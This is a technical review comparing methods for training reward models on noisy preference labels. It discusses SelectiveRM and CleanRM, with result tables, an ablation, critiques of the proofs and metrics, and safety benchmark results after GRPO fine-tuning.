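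Every method trained a small network on frozen embeddings, which are numerical representations of each text from an existing reward model. Training stopped after 30 epochs without improvement, or after 600 epochs at most. The table shows the squared error of the predictions, followed by R², the share of variation in the test labels that the predictions explain. Predicting the average label for every response would give an R² of 0.

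| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected training | 0.083 / 0.087 | 0.120 / 0.395 | 0.089 / 0.642 |
| Forward correction | 0.080 / 0.116 | 0.117 / 0.409 | 0.083 / 0.668 |
| HOC | 0.078 / 0.138 | 0.115 / 0.418 | 0.079 / 0.683 |
| Co-teaching | 0.080 / 0.119 | 0.116 / 0.416 | 0.082 / 0.671 |
| CDR | 0.080 / 0.121 | 0.114 / 0.422 | 0.079 / 0.682 |
| Label Wave | 0.069 / 0.241 | 0.110 / 0.446 | 0.067 / 0.729 |
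| ILDE | 0.066 / 0.275 | 0.108 / 0.456 | 0.062 / 0.752 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.063 / 0.308 | 0.107 / 0.461 | 0.057 / 0.772 |

SelectiveRM had the lowest squared error on all three datasets. ILDE, a 2025 method that softens the labels, was the strongest existing method and had a lower absolute error than SelectiveRM on HelpSteer (0.077 against 0.087). The published results don't include the variation between runs, so differences of 0.001 or 0.002 in squared error mean little.

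### How SelectiveRM chooses its labels

In each batch, SelectiveRM computes the cost of matching the label of response i with the prediction for response j:

C_ij = ‖z_i − z_j‖² + ℓ(r_i, r̂_j)

Here z is a response's embedding, r_i is the recorded label, r̂_j is the prediction and ℓ is the loss. Optimal transport finds the minimum-weight matching that covers a share κ of the batch, for example 80%. The model trains only on the matched labels and predictions.

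Suppose the model gives five similar, good responses a probability of 0.8 each, and one of them has a flipped label. The flipped label has a loss of 1.61 when paired with any of the five predictions, compared with 0.22 for a correct label, so the transport step tends to leave it unmatched.

The share κ in SelectiveRM corresponds to the kept share in small-loss selection. If all responses were so far apart in meaning that a label could only go to its own response, SelectiveRM would keep the share κ of responses with the lowest losses, just as small-loss selection does. When responses are closer in meaning, SelectiveRM can also train the reward model on one response with another's label.

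This option can reinforce errors. Suppose two similar responses have predictions of 0.1 and 0.9 and labels of 1 and 0. Each response has a loss of 2.30 on its own label, so small-loss selection would probably drop both. Swapping the labels reduces each loss to 0.11. If the squared distance between the responses is below about 2.2, the swap gives a lower sum of distance and loss, and SelectiveRM trains the predictions further toward 0 and 1. If the original labels were right, it has trained on two wrong labels. How often this happens depends on the scale of the embeddings, because the published formula adds the distance to the loss without a weight.

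Pan and colleagues set SelectiveRM's κ to one minus Cleanlab's estimate of the noise rate, and found that the best value was close to the true share of clean labels. In tests of Collaborative Reward Modeling (CRM), by contrast, discarding 30% of the pairs worked best when 40% of labels were flipped. SelectiveRM also needs large batches to find similar responses, and its results improved as the batch size rose from 64 to 512. CRM used batches of 64.

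The paper proves an upper bound on the model's loss against the true labels, but only for the responses that SelectiveRM keeps. If the filter kept only easy responses, the model could satisfy this bound and still do badly on the rest. The proof also requires the loss to be bounded and to obey the triangle inequality, but the cross-entropy loss used in the experiments has neither property.

### What the ablation leaves unexplained

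An ablation separated the two parts of the method. These are the R² values:

| Variant | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected training | 0.087 | 0.395 | 0.642 |
| All labels matched, by loss only | 0.123 | 0.401 | 0.684 |
| All labels matched, by loss and meaning | 0.259 | 0.413 | 0.710 |
| Some labels left out, by loss only | 0.279 | 0.450 | 0.751 |
| Full SelectiveRM | 0.308 | 0.461 | 0.772 |

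Leaving labels out accounts for most of the gain, and closeness in meaning adds another 0.01 to 0.03.

The strong results of the loss-only variants are puzzling. If the cost doesn't depend on meaning, any label can be assigned to any response, and only the number of 1s and 0s in the batch matters. Shuffling the labels among the responses would leave the training signal unchanged, so the model couldn't learn from it which responses are good. The R² of 0.751 therefore suggests that the implementation keeps some link between each response and its own label that the description omits. If so, these variants may be close to ordinary small-loss selection, and their results would be evidence for that simpler method.

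### Squared error and ranking

A reward model trained on pairs mainly has to rank responses correctly, and squared error is a poor measure of this. With 20% random flips, a model that averages over them perfectly predicts

q = 0.2 + 0.6p

where p is the probability it would have predicted from clean labels. A perfect classifier would output 0.2 and 0.8 instead of 0 and 1. Its squared error would be 0.04, even though it ranked every good response above every bad one. The gap between uncorrected training and SelectiveRM is smaller than that on every dataset, at 0.013 to 0.032.

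One can estimate how much this shrinkage might matter. Let s be the share of test labels equal to 1. The variance of the labels is s(1 − s), and the published errors and R² values imply that the smaller class makes up about 10% of HelpSteer, 27% of UltraFeedback and 46% of PKU-SafeRLHF. If the clean probabilities p are well calibrated and explain a share R²_c of the variation, the shrunken predictions explain

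R² = 0.84 R²_c − (0.2 − 0.4s)² / (s(1 − s))

Solving for R²_c shows what the uncorrected model would score if averaging were its only problem and the researchers rescaled its predictions to undo it:

| Dataset | Uncorrected R², as published | After rescaling, if it averaged perfectly | SelectiveRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.087 | 0.44 | 0.308 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.395 | 0.52 | 0.461 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.642 | 0.77 | 0.772 |

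In this idealised case, rescaling alone would match or beat SelectiveRM, though the real model probably averaged less exactly. Forward correction is meant to undo the same shrinkage but gained little, which suggests either poor estimates of the flip rates or some memorization. The published figures can't show how much of any method's gain comes from better ranking. Measuring that would require either rescaled predictions or the share of good responses ranked above bad ones.

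### Training for one epoch instead of hundreds

Label Wave uses the ordinary loss and changes only when training stops, yet it closed 67% to 77% of the gap in R² between uncorrected training and SelectiveRM. Most of the uncorrected model's deficit therefore seems to come from training for too long, even though it also used early stopping. This could have happened if the model kept its final weights, from up to 30 epochs after the best validation result, instead of restoring the best ones. The paper doesn't specify which weights were used.

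Fine-tuning a language model on pairs for one epoch ends long before this kind of overtraining can build up. Label Wave would then offer little improvement over ordinary training, and the other methods' lead over ordinary training could shrink too. SelectiveRM's R² is 0.015 to 0.067 higher than Label Wave's, and this difference may show the benefit of SelectiveRM's selection better than its lead over the uncorrected model does.

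The frozen embeddings also make the task easier because they come from a reward model already trained on preference data, so good and bad responses may be fairly easy to separate before training starts. If the reward model started from an ordinary language model, SelectiveRM would need a warm-up period before the losses became informative, which would take up part of the only epoch. Full fine-tuning also lets wrong labels damage the embeddings, which cannot happen in this test.

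However, SelectiveRM's advantage does not depend on embeddings from a reward model. Pan and colleagues repeated the test on PKU-SafeRLHF with Qwen2.5 and LLaMA2 language models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, and SelectiveRM reduced the squared error by 24 to 30%. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it reached an R² of 0.735, higher than the 0.686 from uncorrected training with the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model.

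### Why co-teaching looks weak here and strong in CRM

Co-teaching raised R² by only 0.02 to 0.03 in this comparison, whereas Zhang and colleagues reported RewardBench gains of around 10 points for CRM in several settings. Part of the difference comes from the methods, since CRM also sorts the data, and sorting without filtering produced much of CRM's gain on HH-RLHF. The measures also differ, as RewardBench tests ranking on new kinds of prompt.

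Class imbalance is another likely reason, at least on HelpSteer. About 100 of every 1,000 training examples there should belong to the smaller class. After 20% of labels are flipped, 260 examples carry that class's label, and 180 of those labels are wrong. Early in training, a network that has learned little except to predict the larger class gives all 260 a high loss. If its filter then drops 200 of them at random, it loses about 62 of the 80 correct examples of the smaller class. The second network has the same bias, so exchanging selections doesn't help. Preference pairs avoid this problem because both labels are equally common when the responses come in random order.

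The long training may also have hurt co-teaching, because its two networks tend to become alike over many epochs, as Yu and colleagues found with image classifiers. Here both networks also worked from the same frozen embeddings, whereas CRM's models trained for only two epochs and could develop different internal representations. The weak result is therefore poor evidence against co-teaching for pairwise reward models.

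### CleanRM's comparison

The *CleanRM* paper reports a similar but larger comparison, with 20 existing methods, on the same three datasets. It shares several authors with the SelectiveRM paper and uses nearly the same setup, so it is not an independent check. In this test, Pan and colleagues set each response's flip rate from the predictions of a reward model trained on clean labels. Some of the baselines could use the same trusted 5% of labels as CleanRM. The table shows R² for a selection of methods:

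| Method | Uses clean labels | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected training | No | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Forward correction | No | −0.100 | 0.403 | 0.684 |
| HOC | No | 0.047 | 0.410 | 0.689 |
| Co-teaching | No | 0.006 | 0.407 | 0.685 |
| SelectiveRM | No | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| MW-Net | Yes | 0.062 | 0.423 | 0.716 |
| TrainRef | Yes | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
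| CleanRM | Yes | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

A negative R² means that a model did worse than predicting the average label every time, though its ranking of responses may still be useful. On HelpSteer with uniform 20% flips, a model that gave every response the average noisy label would predict 0.26 instead of the clean average of 0.10, for an R² of −0.28. The model trained without correction scored higher than that, so it had learned something about the responses.

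CleanRM beats SelectiveRM by 0.057 on HelpSteer, 0.025 on UltraFeedback and 0.034 on PKU-SafeRLHF. It is hard to tell how much of this lead comes from the method and how much from the clean labels, because the comparison has no baseline that trains only on the clean labels, or that trains on the noisy ones first and then fine-tunes on the clean ones. Such a baseline might be strong with embeddings this informative. Going by the dataset sizes given earlier, the 5% clean subset has about 1,400 labels on HelpSteer and nearly 6,000 on PKU-SafeRLHF.

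Clean labels alone don't guarantee a good result, as MW-Net shows. It weights training examples by their estimated effect on clean data one training step ahead. Driss and colleagues, who also learn weights from trusted data, found that very short look-aheads significantly harmed their method, and suggest this may explain some earlier negative results. Their reward models were fine-tuned on pairs, so the finding probably applies here too.

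The way the researchers generated the noise may favour CleanRM. They based the flip rates on a reward model's predictions, and CleanRM estimates those rates with a network of almost the same design. Human errors may depend on things the embeddings don't capture, such as how tired an annotator was.

### Safety after reinforcement learning

Both papers then used reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF to fine-tune language models for 20 steps with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. A DeepSeek model judged whether the resulting answers to harmful requests were safe. The table gives the percentage of safe answers on three sets of such requests, HarmBench, FFT and DAN, in that order:

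| Language model | Uncorrected | SelectiveRM | CleanRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.7 / 21.7 / 65.8 | 74.5 / 26.8 / 68.4 | – |
| LLaMA2-7B | 95.3 / 78.4 / 78.2 | 96.5 / 82.0 / 79.5 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.5 / 28.7 / 59.5 | 72.7 / 43.2 / 66.1 | 79.4 / 51.5 / 75.0 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 52.2 / 39.9 / 46.3 | 64.8 / 54.4 / 53.1 | 69.6 / 58.2 / 57.5 |

These results are better evidence of improved ranking than the squared errors are. GRPO subtracts the average reward of a prompt's responses from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If the reward is the predicted probability, shrinking every prediction from p to 0.2 + 0.6p doesn't change the normalized rewards, so a method can't improve these results merely by undoing the shrinkage.

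The gains in the SelectiveRM paper are small. On HarmBench, with 2,000 test cases, Qwen2.5 improves by 1.8 points, which is slightly more than the standard error of about 1.4 points for the difference between two independent samples. The gains in the CleanRM paper are too large to come from the choice of test cases, although neither paper reports how much results vary between training runs. The tests count any refusal as safe and don't measure helpfulness, so a language model that refused every request would score 100%.

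Noisy labels may do unusually little harm to safety scores. In Afsharrad and colleagues' noise experiments with HelpSteer2, RewardBench safety scores stayed between 74% and 90% until all the training labels were random.

### Evidence from fine-tuned pairwise models

No one appears to have independently replicated either comparison or published a study that runs the same range of methods on reward models fine-tuned on pairs. Several papers cover parts of the question.

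Forward correction has some independent support. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, propose a loss for pairwise reward models:

−log[(exp(m) + a) / (exp(m) + 1)], with a = ε/(1 − ε)

This is forward correction in another form, since the two losses differ only by the constant log(1 − ε) and so have the same gradient at every margin m. The researchers tune a instead of estimating the flip rate, and report that their losses outperform existing ones across several datasets. Forward correction may therefore help more with pairs than its modest gains on single ratings suggest, perhaps because the single-rating test relied on an estimated transition matrix.

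They also argue that overestimating the flip rate is harmless. Their proof assumes that the better response would win every comparison if there were no labeling errors, in which case the ideal margin is infinite. Under Bradley–Terry, true margins are finite, and overestimating the flip rate makes the learned margins too large, although it doesn't change the ranking.

Other pairwise studies compare new kinds of reward model with the standard one. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) swaps the chosen and rejected responses in a fixed share of pairs, and trains for two epochs with LoRA or one epoch with full fine-tuning. This is much closer to normal practice than 600 epochs on frozen embeddings. However, the new model's learning rate is five times the baseline's with LoRA and ten times with full fine-tuning. Over so few epochs, this difference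 could affect how much each model fits the flipped labels, so a gain is hard to attribute to the model's design alone.

*PaTaRM* compares a standard Bradley–Terry model with a generative reward model. The standard model's best performance fell steadily as more labels were flipped, but flipping 10 to 20% of them improved the generative model. *PaTaRM* suggests that mild noise disrupts superficial patterns the model would otherwise rely on. The generative model also held up far better when 50% of labels were flipped. Labels are uninformative at that rate, so whatever the model still got right must have come from its pretraining or other parts of its training. The result is therefore little evidence about learning from noisy labels.

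*Clean First, Align Later* (2025) benchmarks 13 methods that clean the data before training. These methods identify unreliable pairs using a language model as a judge, reward models or simple heuristics, then remove the pairs or flip their labels. This is the closest pairwise counterpart to the comparison by Pan and colleagues, but it covers filtering and relabelling, so it can't be used to rank co-teaching, loss correction or early stopping on the same pairs.
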